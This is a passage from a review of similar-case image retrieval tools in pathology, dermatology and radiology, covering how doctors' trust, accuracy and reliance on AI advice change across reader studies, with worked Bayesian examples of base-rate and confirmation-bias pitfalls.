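The pathologists soon used the tools to test diagnoses as well as to improve searches. Some searched over several rounds, and became more confident in a suspected diagnosis when each round returned more similar-looking images with that diagnosis. If the images shifted towards another diagnosis, they took this as a sign that they might be wrong. But the later rounds are not independent evidence, because the pathologist has chosen what to search for, which creates a risk of confirmation bias.

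For borderline cases, some pathologists moved the "fused glands" slider back and forth and looked at the diagnoses of the images that appeared. The images ranged from separate glands, mostly grade 3, to fused glands, mostly grade 4, and the pathologists could judge where the patient's tissue belonged in that range. Because neighbouring grades have no sharp boundary, a series of examples is more useful here than a single close match.

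The list of sliders also worked as a checklist. One participant said that seeing a feature named there could remind them to consider it. The region tool helped with mixed tissue by letting participants deal with one pattern at a time.

### Testing a surprising result

An unexpected search result may mean that the search has matched something irrelevant, or that the pathologist has missed something. One participant began to doubt their reading of the slide when the search kept returning images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, in which abnormal cells line a gland but have not spread beyond it.

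To find out what caused a search result, pathologists removed the feature they suspected and searched again. For example, if a large benign gland juts into an image of small, suspicious ones and the search returns mostly benign tissue, the pathologist crops out the large gland. If the benign results disappear, that gland probably caused them. If they persist, the network must also be matching the small glands to benign tissue, and the pathologist has a reason to look at them again. Some participants came to crop out troublesome areas before searching.

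The test provides information about the search but doesn't settle the diagnosis, because the feature the pathologist removed may have been real evidence. Cropping also makes SMILY compare a smaller image with a different set of archive patches, so some results would change even if the suspect gland had not affected the original search. A simple control would be to crop out an unsuspicious area of the same size and see whether the results change as much.

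Newer software can alter one feature of the tissue without changing the rest of the image. *CPathOGen* (2026) describes an image generator, trained on 1.4 million tiles from 1,114 slides, that makes such edits so that researchers can measure how a model's prediction changes. A map of where a model focuses doesn't show which feature of the highlighted tissue influenced the prediction. *SCALE* (2026) extends the method to whole slides. In a blinded test of its edits, pathologists judged the edited image closer to the requested appearance than the original in 58 of 60 assessments.

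*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that edited tissue images can contain unrealistic textures or biologically impossible structures, so an expert has to check them. These editing methods test predictive models, but they should also work for a search tool if researchers compare the nearest neighbours before and after an edit.

### Was the higher trust warranted?

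Both versions in the 2019 study searched with the same network, but only one had refinement tools, which let users do something about a bad result. Some of the extra trust in that version was reasonable, and pathologists who rated it as better at finding things were right, because blinded raters had confirmed that the tools bring up more of whatever the user asks for. The study has no clear result on whether the tools lead to better diagnoses.

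The ratings for benevolence, which is roughly how far the system seems to act in the user's interest, are harder to justify. They rose by 3.2 points, compared with 1.3 for capability, but software that responds to requests will seem to act in the user's interest even if its results are poor. Cai and colleagues warn that users may believe results are improving when they are not.

More general experiments show that trust can rise or fall independently of accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave feedback to an AI system trusted it less than people who gave none, whether or not its accuracy had improved. The researchers suspect that giving feedback made the errors more noticeable. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence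 that people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they have even a little control over it, but become frustrated if their feedback has no visible effect. SMILY's users saw the results change as soon as they moved a slider, which may be why their trust rose.

Trust is useful when it is high for good results and low for bad ones. Cai and colleagues could not test whether pathologists' trust followed this pattern because they asked about it only once, at the end. They would have had to ask after every search and check whether trust was higher when the retrieved images pointed to the right diagnosis.

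### Interactive search and accuracy

*Preclinical Evaluation of an Interactive Image Search System of Oral Pathology* (Herdiantoputri, Komura and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on accuracy. In the study, 15 general pathologists and 13 oral pathologists diagnosed ten tumours using Luigi-Oral, an interactive tool that searches 54,676 image patches from 603 cases, covering 85 categories of oral tumour. With the tool, accuracy rose by 12.05% for the first diagnosis and by 21.61% when any of three diagnoses could count. Both gains were statistically significant.

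The improvement was greater for tumours with few examples in the archive, probably because pathologists know these least well. Herdiantoputri and colleagues compared interactive search with no search, so they couldn't measure how much the interaction added. Measuring that would require a third group that receives a fixed list of search results.

Some of the remaining errors came from unsuitable queries, so steering takes skill. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of region matters. Their tool searches 137 cases from a Munich hospital, and either a pathologist or an attention network can pick the region to search with. With the best of four embedding networks, the first result had the right diagnosis for 62.5% of queries when a pathologist chose the region and about 53.5%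 when the attention network did, with each tumour type weighted equally. The other three embedding networks also did better with the pathologist's regions, by two to seven percentage points. If the pathologist knew the diagnoses when choosing regions for the study, the advantage would be smaller in practice.

The Munich tool also avoids blurring different patterns into one average, which was a weakness of SMILY's example tool. It cuts the region into patches and averages them all only if they look alike. Otherwise it sorts them into groups and searches with each group separately. It then ranks each archive case by

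score = F + (1 − e^(−n/5)) · B

F measures how well the case matches every part of the query, and B measures how well the case's n retrieved patches match the query in return. B counts for only 18% of its value with one retrieved patch and 95% with 15. A case that resembles the query in a single spot, perhaps by coincidence, therefore gets little credit.

Pathologists can open any retrieved case and see where on the slide the matching patches lie. This lets them check whether the match involves tumour or something irrelevant, without cropping and searching again. The score is a less reliable check, because even with the best network, a correct case scored higher than an incorrect one only about 75% of the time. Roesel and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool improves diagnoses.

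### Typed requests and trainable models

The pathologists in the 2019 study wanted more sliders, such as one for dividing cells. Typed requests would remove the need to prepare a direction for each concept. Wang and colleagues built PathSearch to accept text as well as slides. *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines an image and a written request in one query.

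Their system, HOMIE, uses a language model that can also process images to turn the whole query into a single embedding. A simpler method embeds the image and the words separately and adds the two embeddings, which is much the same arithmetic as moving a slider. On 488 queries made from textbook images and captions, HOMIE ranked the right image first in 52.7% of searches, compared with 47.9% for the best method based on addition. Its lead was far larger, 79.8% against 44.3%, when the query contained several images and the answer was a caption. No pathologists used either method in these tests.

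Other tools let pathologists change the model itself. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, watched eight pathologists use Impetus, which looks for tumours in lymph nodes and learns from the labels they add. The researchers concluded that pathologists can provide labels as they work if the software shows them how their labels improve the model. *A pathologist–AI collaboration framework for enhancing diagnostic accuracies and efficiencies* describes nuclei.io, a Stanford tool that lets pathologists train their own models, and reports benefits in two crossover studies. With retraining, a wrong label can affect later patients, whereas a wrong slider setting affects only one search.

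Several recent systems have had little or no testing with real users. In *Conditional Random Fields for Interactive Refinement of Histopathological Predictions* (2026), a program stands in for the pathologist and corrects five misclassified patches at a time. Accuracy rose by 5.1% on average after 100 corrections, but a real pathologist would need time to find the mistakes and would make some too. *Beyond the Monitor* (2025) presents PathVis, a mixed-reality headset application that arranges the five most similar slides around the patient's. The user selects a region with eye movements and hand gestures. Its developers have not yet run a formal user study, and informal trials suggest that outlining a complicated region this way still needs work.

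## Do similar cases help experts decide when to overrule an AI diagnosis?

There is little evidence that they do. In an experiment with 220 physicians, comparing the patient's chest X-ray with an example of the AI's diagnosis did not measurably help them reject wrong advice. When the advice was right, the comparison led to more mistakes than marking the suspicious area did. Orthopaedists who saw similar cases instead of a diagnosis corrected only six more errors than they introduced in 288 readings.

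These experiments tested two arrangements. In one, the software gives a diagnosis and shows similar cases to justify it, so the doctor has to judge the AI's answer. In the other, the software shows similar cases instead of a diagnosis, and doctors use them to check their own diagnoses.

### Counting the switches

A rise in average accuracy doesn't show that doctors overrule the AI at the right times. To find that out, researchers have to record the doctor's first answer, show the advice, and then record the final answer. The first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong, so every case falls into one of four groups. In this invented example, two doctors read the same 100 cases:

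| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Doctor A: correct at the end | Doctor B: correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both doctors start with 70 correct diagnoses and finish with 80. But Doctor A simply copies the AI, while Doctor B keeps most of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicts. Two rates bring out the difference:

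over-reliance = (right first answers given up for wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice)

under-reliance = (wrong first answers kept despite right advice) / (all wrong first answers that met right advice)

Doctor A's over-reliance is 100% and under-reliance 0%. Doctor B's are 20% and 40%.

The difference matters most when the AI becomes less accurate, for instance at a hospital with a different scanner. Suppose it is right in 55 of the 100 cases, made up of 45 of the 70 that the doctors get right by themselves and 10 of the other 30. If both doctors behave as before, Doctor A makes 55 correct diagnoses, 15 fewer than without help. Doctor B makes 71, which includes the 45 cases that doctor and AI both get right, 20 of the 25 that only the doctor gets right, and 6 of the 10 that only the AI gets right.

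Real experts seem to fall between the two. In the 2020 dermatology study by Tschandl and colleagues, deliberately wrong probabilities misled even experts. The study also found that when the network's top diagnosis differed from their own, experts switched to it 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% of the time if they were not. These experts saw percentages but no similar cases, and the two figures do not separate good switches from bad ones.

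### An example beside the verdict

A US experiment from 2022 tested example images as a justification for AI advice. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of all 220 were residents. For each of eight cases, they looked at a chest X-ray and a short clinical history, then saw a suggested diagnosis. The researchers told them the advice came from an AI system about as good as experts, but radiologists had prepared it, and it was right for six cases and wrong for two.

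Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's.

| | Marked region | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
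| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

When the advice was right, physicians shown the example image made about twice as many mistakes as those shown the region marked with a box. The largest gap was for a broken rib, which 64% diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with an example. Unlike an X-ray of someone else's broken rib, a box shows where to look for the break.

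When the advice was wrong, the physicians with the example did 2.5 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation that treats all the readings as independent gives a plausible range from 6 points worse to 11 points better. The experiment was too small to rule out that examples offer some protection against wrong advice.

The researchers also measured trust by how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Physicians did so faster when shown marked regions than when shown examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. They may not have noticed this difference, since the type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. The clearest effect of showing examples instead of marked regions was that physicians made less use of good advice. Slower agreement would be an advantage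 if they used the extra time to separate good advice from bad.

Radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognising wrong advice. On a usefulness scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points lower.

The experiment cannot show how often physicians over-relied on the advice, because they did not record a diagnosis before seeing it. Some of the roughly 75% who were wrong after bad advice would have been wrong anyway. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the example helped or hurt compared with no explanation. Each physician saw one hand-picked example of the suggested disease, while a search tool would show several cases chosen for their resemblance to the patient's.

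In *The explainability paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) asked users of digital pathology about sample explanation methods, including prototypes, which are typical examples of a category. The pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations. But this preference doesn't show that such explanations would help them catch more of the AI's mistakes, and the chest X-ray experiment showed that explanations can change doctors' decisions without changing their opinions of the advice.

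### Retrieved images and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used retrieved images instead of a single typical example. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 skin photographs each, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Depending on their group, the physicians saw the AI's diagnosis alone or with a heat map, similar images or text written by a language model. The similar images always showed the condition the AI predicted.

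The physicians gained 25.8 percentage points in accuracy with the diagnosis alone and 17.7 with the text, though this difference could be due to chance. The gain with similar images was in between. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy with any of the four kinds of support, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to it.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians would rarely have been right without help. Their first diagnosis without help was correct only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, they would have been right without help in about 44 of the roughly 380 readings they did with wrong advice, or about 11 for each kind of support. A tool could have misled doctors in several of those 11 readings without producing a significant result.

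Xu and colleagues also identified "deferential" physicians, who got no case right when the AI was wrong. These physicians had been less accurate at the start, but that partly follows from the definition, since a more accurate physician is more likely to be right at least once when the AI is wrong.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This fits the idea that a doctor needs some knowledge of the disease to reject a wrong AI diagnosis, whatever images the software shows.

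### Cases in place of a verdict

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) removed the AI's diagnosis altogether. They call their approach frictional AI because it deliberately leaves some of the work to the doctor. They hope that doctors who still have to interpret the images will stay alert and keep their skills.

Sixteen orthopaedists, ten of them spine specialists and six residents, each read 18 spine X-rays and decided whether a vertebra was broken. After each answer, the software used cosine similarity to find three cases in its archive, two with the diagnosis the doctor had just given and one with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer.

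| First answer | Final answer | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% (p = 0.53). The doctors changed their minds only 16 times, 11 of them for the better. If good and bad changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

The doctors kept 50 of their 61 wrong answers. The display may partly explain this, because two of the three cases shown always agreed with the doctor's first answer, even when it was wrong. Doctors who went by the majority would have confirmed their own opinion. The single opposing case could change their minds only if it looked clearly more like the patient's X-ray than the other two did.

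Cabitza and colleagues report that when doctors' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell, and they treat this as a benefit. But some of the added confidence may have been misplaced, because doctors whose first answer was wrong also saw two cases that supported it.

The percentages for each group imply that the specialists corrected ten wrong answers and made two new errors, while the residents corrected one and made three. The residents had less room to improve because they started at 83% accuracy, compared with 76% for the specialists. Yet the residents rated the similar cases as more useful. These numbers are too small to show that retrieval harms residents, but they are a reason not to judge such a tool by how useful its users find it.

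Some of the retrieved cases were misleading. One X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to detect without a CT or MRI scan, but the most similar cases in the archive had no fracture. Another patient had no fracture, but the most similar case did. Cabitza and colleagues consider the first kind of error more serious, because a missed fracture may go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan that settles the question.

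### When the neighbours repeat the error

If a classifier and an image search share one network, the similar cases are likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes. In the 2020 dermatology study, one network produced both the probabilities and the similar images.

The classifier and the search use the same embedding. If the network places a melanoma among harmless moles, the classifier will label it a mole and the search will return moles as its nearest neighbours. Both results come from the same misplacement, so the neighbours are not independent evidence for the diagnosis, though a doctor may take them as such.

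Bayes' rule shows how much the agreement should count:

odds that the AI is right, given agreement = (odds before) × P(agreement if the AI is right) / P(agreement if the AI is wrong)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the odds that a diagnosis is correct are 4 to 1. A colleague who judges the case independently might agree with 80% of the AI's right diagnoses and 20% of its wrong ones. If the colleague agrees, the odds rise to 4 × 0.80 / 0.20 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the AI is right. Similar cases retrieved using the AI's own network might agree with 95% of its right diagnoses but also with 85% of its wrong ones. The doctor would learn almost nothing from their agreement, which raises the odds only to 4 × 0.95 / 0.85 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

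Disagreement is more informative. In the same example, the neighbours contradict 5% of the right diagnoses and 15% of the wrong ones, so the odds that the diagnosis is right fall to 4 × 0.05 / 0.15 = 1.3 to 1, or 57%. A doctor who sees mostly melanomas beside a diagnosis of "mole" has good reason to look again, even though the same network produced both.

This warning disappears if the software retrieves only cases with the AI's diagnosis, as in the study by Xu and colleagues. The labels then always match the AI's diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong, so they provide no evidence and only the resemblance between the images can help.

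The 95% and 85% are invented, but developers could measure the real figures for their own tools. They would split cases with confirmed diagnoses into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then count how often the neighbours' majority diagnosis matches the classifier's in each group. Overall accuracy can't replace this count, because two methods can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes.

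A search that uses a different network, trained on different images, should be a more independent check on the AI's diagnosis. But the similar cases it finds may have the same wrong diagnosis, because an early melanoma that looks like a mole is difficult for any network.

### Can a doctor see a poor match?

One reply to the independence argument is that doctors can look at the images as well as the labels. The pathologists in the study by Cai and colleagues did this when a result surprised them.

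How well similar cases help a doctor catch an AI error depends on why the network made it. If the network matched two skin photographs because both contain a ruler, the lesions may look nothing alike, and a dermatologist can dismiss the result at once. But if it mistook a melanoma for a mole because the melanoma looks like one, the retrieved moles will be convincing matches. Doctors are therefore most likely to accept the AI's errors in the cases where an independent check would be most valuable.

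A poor match does not prove that the diagnosis is wrong. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found signs of this problem when nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and parts of training images that the model had treated as similar.

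The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, then to 14.3 with the similar images, though the second drop could be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better, on average, if they had overruled it less.

Several participants noticed poor matches. One wrote that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another lost interest in the algorithm and stopped looking at its estimates, and this participant's average error rose by 4.4 days in the final round. The explanations may have been as bad as this participant thought, but the estimates were still useful. Another participant, who found it interesting to see how the AI reached its answer, also got worse, by 4.6 days.

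Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by adapting the four outcomes to a task in which answers can be more or less wrong. If the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, moving towards it counted as appropriate and not doing so counted as under-reliance. If the model's estimate was further from the truth, moving towards it counted as over-reliance. Participants' decisions were appropriate 65.8% of the time with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the similar images, but the difference was not significant. With the images, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

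This measure can count an improvement as a mistake. Suppose a fetus is 100 days old, the sonographer first estimates 97 days and the model estimates 104. If the sonographer then changes the estimate to 99, the error shrinks from three days to one, but the change counts as over-reliance because the model's estimate was further off than the sonographer's first one.

The participants also had little experience of judging whether two heads looked equally old, because sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head. A radiologist comparing two lung scans might recognise a bad match more reliably and draw a better conclusion from it.

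### Few studies count overrides

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 record a doctor's first answer, vary whether the AI is right, and show similar cases. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were not skin specialists, and the participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study had no training in the exact task. No one appears to have published how often pathologists, dermatologists or radiologists over-rely or under-rely on an AI diagnosis in their own field when they see similar cases beside it.

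Some newer research tests text explanations instead. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. This may matter for retrieval because many tools arrange similar cases by disease, which also gives the reader a list of possible diagnoses. Images might make the wrong diagnoses easier to reject, but the study did not test images.

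Xu and colleagues found that showing physicians the AI's answer before they made their own diagnosis generally increased the share of deferential physicians, by 19 percentage points among those who also saw a text explanation. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu's explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), is that clinicians who already have a diagnosis in mind check the AI against their own training.

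Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If the two differ, the software could show similar cases or conflicting features. They did not test this arrangement. For a fair comparison, the software would need to retrieve equal numbers of the closest cases of each diagnosis, so that the doctor could see which group looks more like the patient's image.

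## When do similar cases mislead an expert?

Similar cases can mislead an expert when a different disease looks the same, or when the archive's mix of diseases differs from the clinic's. They can also mislead when an archived diagnosis is wrong, when the archive has no cases of the patient's disease, or when readers adjust a search until the results match their own opinion. In most reader studies, confidence did not clearly rise more than accuracy, but in two tests confidence rose while accuracy changed little.

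### Diagnosis by resemblance

Doctors compare patients with earlier ones with or without software. In three experiments reported in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991), residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders after seeing other cases. They did better when a new case resembled one they had already seen. Earlier cases of the same disease that looked different helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having the disease in mind. The effect lasted at least two weeks and was about the same whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or had to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing.

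A similar earlier case helps when it has the same disease as the current one and can do harm when it doesn't. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, found that the examples used to teach diagnostic rules in dermatology substantially biased later diagnoses. According to *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, resemblance to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology studies. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts made many of their errors on skin slides that were easy for residents, which fits the idea that experts confuse a patient with a similar earlier one. Doctors probably cannot observe this process in themselves (Norman, Young and Brooks, 2007), so asking them whether a retrieved case influenced them may not reveal much.

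Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested the harmful side directly in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Thirty-six residents in internal medicine in Rotterdam first judged the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different disease. Finally, they diagnosed the four look-alikes again after reviewing the findings systematically, which the researchers call reflection. The table shows average scores out of 4:

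| Residents | Other cases | Look-alikes, quick diagnosis | Look-alikes, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in their first year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| 18 in their second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alikes and gave the earlier, wrong diagnosis about twice as often as they did for cases without a look-alike. The first-year residents did better on them. Both groups scored higher after reflection, but nobody had a second attempt without it, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

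The strength of the bias varied in later experiments. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled that disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they had not read about. But *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used Mamede's method with 117 residents and found no significant bias.

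Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, tested whether seeing one similar case biases doctors toward its diagnosis. They wrote cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well, such as pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Participants gave the first diagnosis of each pair in 36% of readings after seeing a similar case of it and in 47% when they had seen no related case, but the difference was not significant. Earlier cases helped medical students name one of the two plausible diagnoses, but made no difference to emergency residents and senior physicians.

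None of these experiments shows how strongly a retrieved case would sway a doctor. A case on the screen is easier to check than a memory, because the doctor can look for differences. But software chooses cases because they resemble the patient's, and it usually shows several at once.

### When another disease looks the same

The clearest sign that retrieval can do harm comes from three of the 48 orbital masses in the Berlin study. For each of these, two of three radiologists were right without the tool, and none of three were right with it. Average accuracy in the study still rose by ten percentage points.

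Chance could account for some of this. Suppose two of a case's six readers would get it right with or without the tool. Of the 15 possible pairs of readers, three come entirely from the group without the tool, so the pattern would appear in one in five such cases even if the tool had no effect. Three cases are harder to attribute to chance than one, unless many of the 48 masses had exactly two correct readers.

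Rumberger and colleagues did not evaluate whether confusing or irrelevant results misled the radiologists. They found no clear relationship between how well the software retrieved a disease and how accurately radiologists diagnosed it, which is some evidence that bad search results were not the main cause of errors. However, they had only about seven readings with the tool per disease (144 readings across 20 diseases), so they could easily have missed a relationship.

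The benefit also seemed to depend on the type of disease. For inflammation and infection, radiologists were right in 56% of readings when they used only their usual references and 78% when they used only the tool. For benign masses, the figures were 43% and 44%. The tool may therefore do little for some kinds of mass, but these groups are small and the radiologists chose which reference to use.

When two diseases look almost identical on a scan, as cysts and fibroadenomas do on mammograms, a search will return examples of both. The number of each will depend mostly on how many the archive contains.

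### When the archive's mix differs from the clinic's

Suppose 12 of the 16 archive images most similar to a skin lesion show melanoma, as do half of the images in the whole archive. In a clinic where only 5% of lesions are melanomas, the lesion has about a 14% chance of being melanoma, not 75%.

Bayes' rule gives the figure. The odds among the neighbours depend on how much more often melanomas have this appearance than other lesions do (the likelihood ratio, LR) and on the odds of melanoma in the archive:

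12 / 4 = LR × (0.50 / 0.50)

LR is therefore 3. To apply it to a patient, the odds in the clinic replace those in the archive:

odds in the clinic = 3 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.158

probability = 0.158 / (1 + 0.158) = 0.136, or about 14%

For any search in which m of k neighbours have the disease, the formula is

odds in the clinic = [m / (k − m)] × [c / (1 − c)] / [a / (1 − a)]

where a is the share of archive images that show the disease and c is the share of the clinic's patients or lesions with it. The neighbours are still useful evidence, since they almost triple the probability of melanoma. A doctor who reads "12 of 16" as 75% gives them far too much weight.

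The calculation assumes that the 16 neighbours represent lesions with this appearance. Sixteen is a small sample, and the true share of melanomas among such lesions in the archive could plausibly be from 50% to 90%. In the clinic, this range corresponds to a probability of melanoma between about 5% and 32%.

It also assumes that melanomas and harmless lesions each look the same in the archive as in the clinic. This is often untrue of harmless lesions. Many archives consist largely of lesions that looked suspicious enough to remove, so the harmless ones resemble melanoma more than ordinary moles do. An appearance that is three times as common among melanomas as among harmless lesions in such an archive may be ten times as common in the clinic, and 14% would then be too low.

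The starting figure of 5% must also suit the patient, so it should be higher for someone who has had a melanoma before. But if the doctor raises it because the lesion looks odd, the lesion's appearance counts twice, once in the starting figure and again in the search results.

An archive with few melanomas causes the opposite mistake. In Baldi and colleagues' skin archive, 288 of 24,804 images (1.2%) show melanoma. If four of 16 neighbours from this archive were melanomas, the LR would be about 28 and the probability of melanoma in the same clinic about 60%, even though harmless lesions would outnumber melanomas three to one among the neighbours. The software marks each of the first 24 results with a coloured dot for its diagnosis, so a doctor can easily count the dots and draw the wrong conclusion.

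That 60% could be too high, because the 288 images show only 94 different melanomas. If all four matches were photographs of one lesion, they would be much weaker evidence than matches from four patients.

### Wrong and missing diagnoses

Some archived diagnoses are based on appearance, which is also what the search compares. Baldi and colleagues had two pathologists examine every lesion that looked suspicious. For ethical reasons, they did not remove clearly benign lesions, so these entered the archive without tissue proof. An early melanoma that looked harmless would have entered the archive as a mole. A doctor who later searched with an image of a similar melanoma could find it and be reassured by the label.

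Labelling errors do more damage when they cluster among similar-looking cases than when they are random. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, a list of 16 retrieved cases would contain fewer than one wrong label on average. But melanomas that look like moles also tend to look like one another, so a search can return several with the same wrong label. An archive with a low overall error rate can therefore be unreliable for the patients whose disease is easy to miss.

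In radiology, an archive of unconfirmed reports could contain many errors. Rumberger and colleagues cite a study of lacrimal (tear) gland tumours in which diagnoses from images agreed only moderately with those from tissue (kappa 0.45). They also cite an error rate of 32% when radiologists looked back at abnormal scans. For their own archive, they accepted only cases with diagnoses confirmed by tissue or clinical evidence.

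Even a perfectly labelled archive can mislead if it doesn't contain the patient's disease, because most tools return the nearest cases even when they aren't similar. The Berlin study could not measure this risk because its archive contained every disease in the test. Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 10 points when the archive contains the disease and lowers it by 20 points (an invented figure) when it doesn't. The average benefit would disappear once a third of patients had a disease missing from the archive.

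### Searching until the results agree

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A search tool with adjustable settings gives users more opportunity to do this. Some of SMILY's users, for example, became more confident in a diagnosis over several searches that they had steered themselves.

The more searches a reader tries, the less it means that one of them agrees. Suppose a search supports the reader's suspicion 80% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the reader searches once and the result agrees, the odds that the suspicion is right rise by a factor of 0.80 / 0.30, or 2.7. Now suppose the reader adjusts the search up to four times and stops as soon as it agrees. If each attempt is independent, the chance of agreement at some point is

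1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% if the suspicion is right

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76.0% if it is wrong

The odds now rise by a factor of only 1.3. A reader who started with even odds should be 73% sure after a single search that agreed, but 57% sure after searching until one agreed. Real searches of the same slide are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

Readers can bias a search in good faith. Norman, Young and Brooks note that an early hypothesis can lead doctors to reinterpret critical findings. A pathologist who suspects fused glands may see fusion in an ambiguous gland, draw the search box around it and retrieve cases with fused glands. Features are also hard to identify. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, 71 pathologists and trainees examined slides of inflammatory skin diseases. Their average accuracy was 66% for the findings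 and 37% for the diagnoses, and it did not improve consistently with experience.

A fairer procedure would be to search for the main rival diagnosis with equal effort and compare the best matches from both searches.

### Does confidence rise more than accuracy?

Most of the studies that measured both found that confidence and accuracy rose together:

| Test | Accuracy without → with the tool | Confidence without → with the tool |
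|---|---|---|
| Orbital masses (Rumberger and colleagues) | 63% → 74% | Confident in 74% → 78% of readings |
| Lung disease, same patients (Böttcher and colleagues) | 36% → 46% | Highly confident in 32% → 32% of readings |
| Liver cancer grading (PathSearch) | 51% → 81% | Average rating 7.40 → 8.01 |
| Lymph-node metastases (PathSearch) | 85% → 91% | Average rating 8.13 → 8.87 |
| Skin lesions, doctors (Gassner and colleagues) | 62% → 85% | Average rating 3.11 → 3.86 |
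| Skin lesions, students (Sadeghi and colleagues) | 52% → 61% | Average rating 3.47 → 3.70 |
| Spine fractures (Cabitza and colleagues) | 79% → 81% | Rose about twice as often as it fell |

A gain of 0.6 on a rating scale is not directly comparable to a gain of 30 percentage points in accuracy. The first two studies report both measures as percentages, and in each study accuracy rose more.

In the PathSearch study, the same four pathologists did both the lymph node and liver cancer tasks. Their confidence rose slightly more for lymph nodes, although their accuracy improved only a fifth as much. One of them became more confident about lymph nodes while getting one fewer slide right. Seeing similar cases may therefore increase confidence whether or not it improves the diagnosis, as the spine study also suggests.

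Greater confidence is most dangerous when the diagnosis is wrong. In the Zurich skin study, confidence rose even for wrong diagnoses, though much less than for correct ones. This smaller rise may still be a concern, because the retrieved images had helped readers correct many of their mistakes. The remaining mistakes were probably on harder lesions, for which confidence might have been expected to fall.

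Even without a search tool, doctors' confidence is an imperfect guide to whether they are right. The residents tested by Staal and colleagues were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. But differences in average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents, so more confident residents were hardly more accurate. Residents wanted to consult references in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors searched for similar cases only when they felt unsure, they would miss many of their errors.

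### Remedies and their tests

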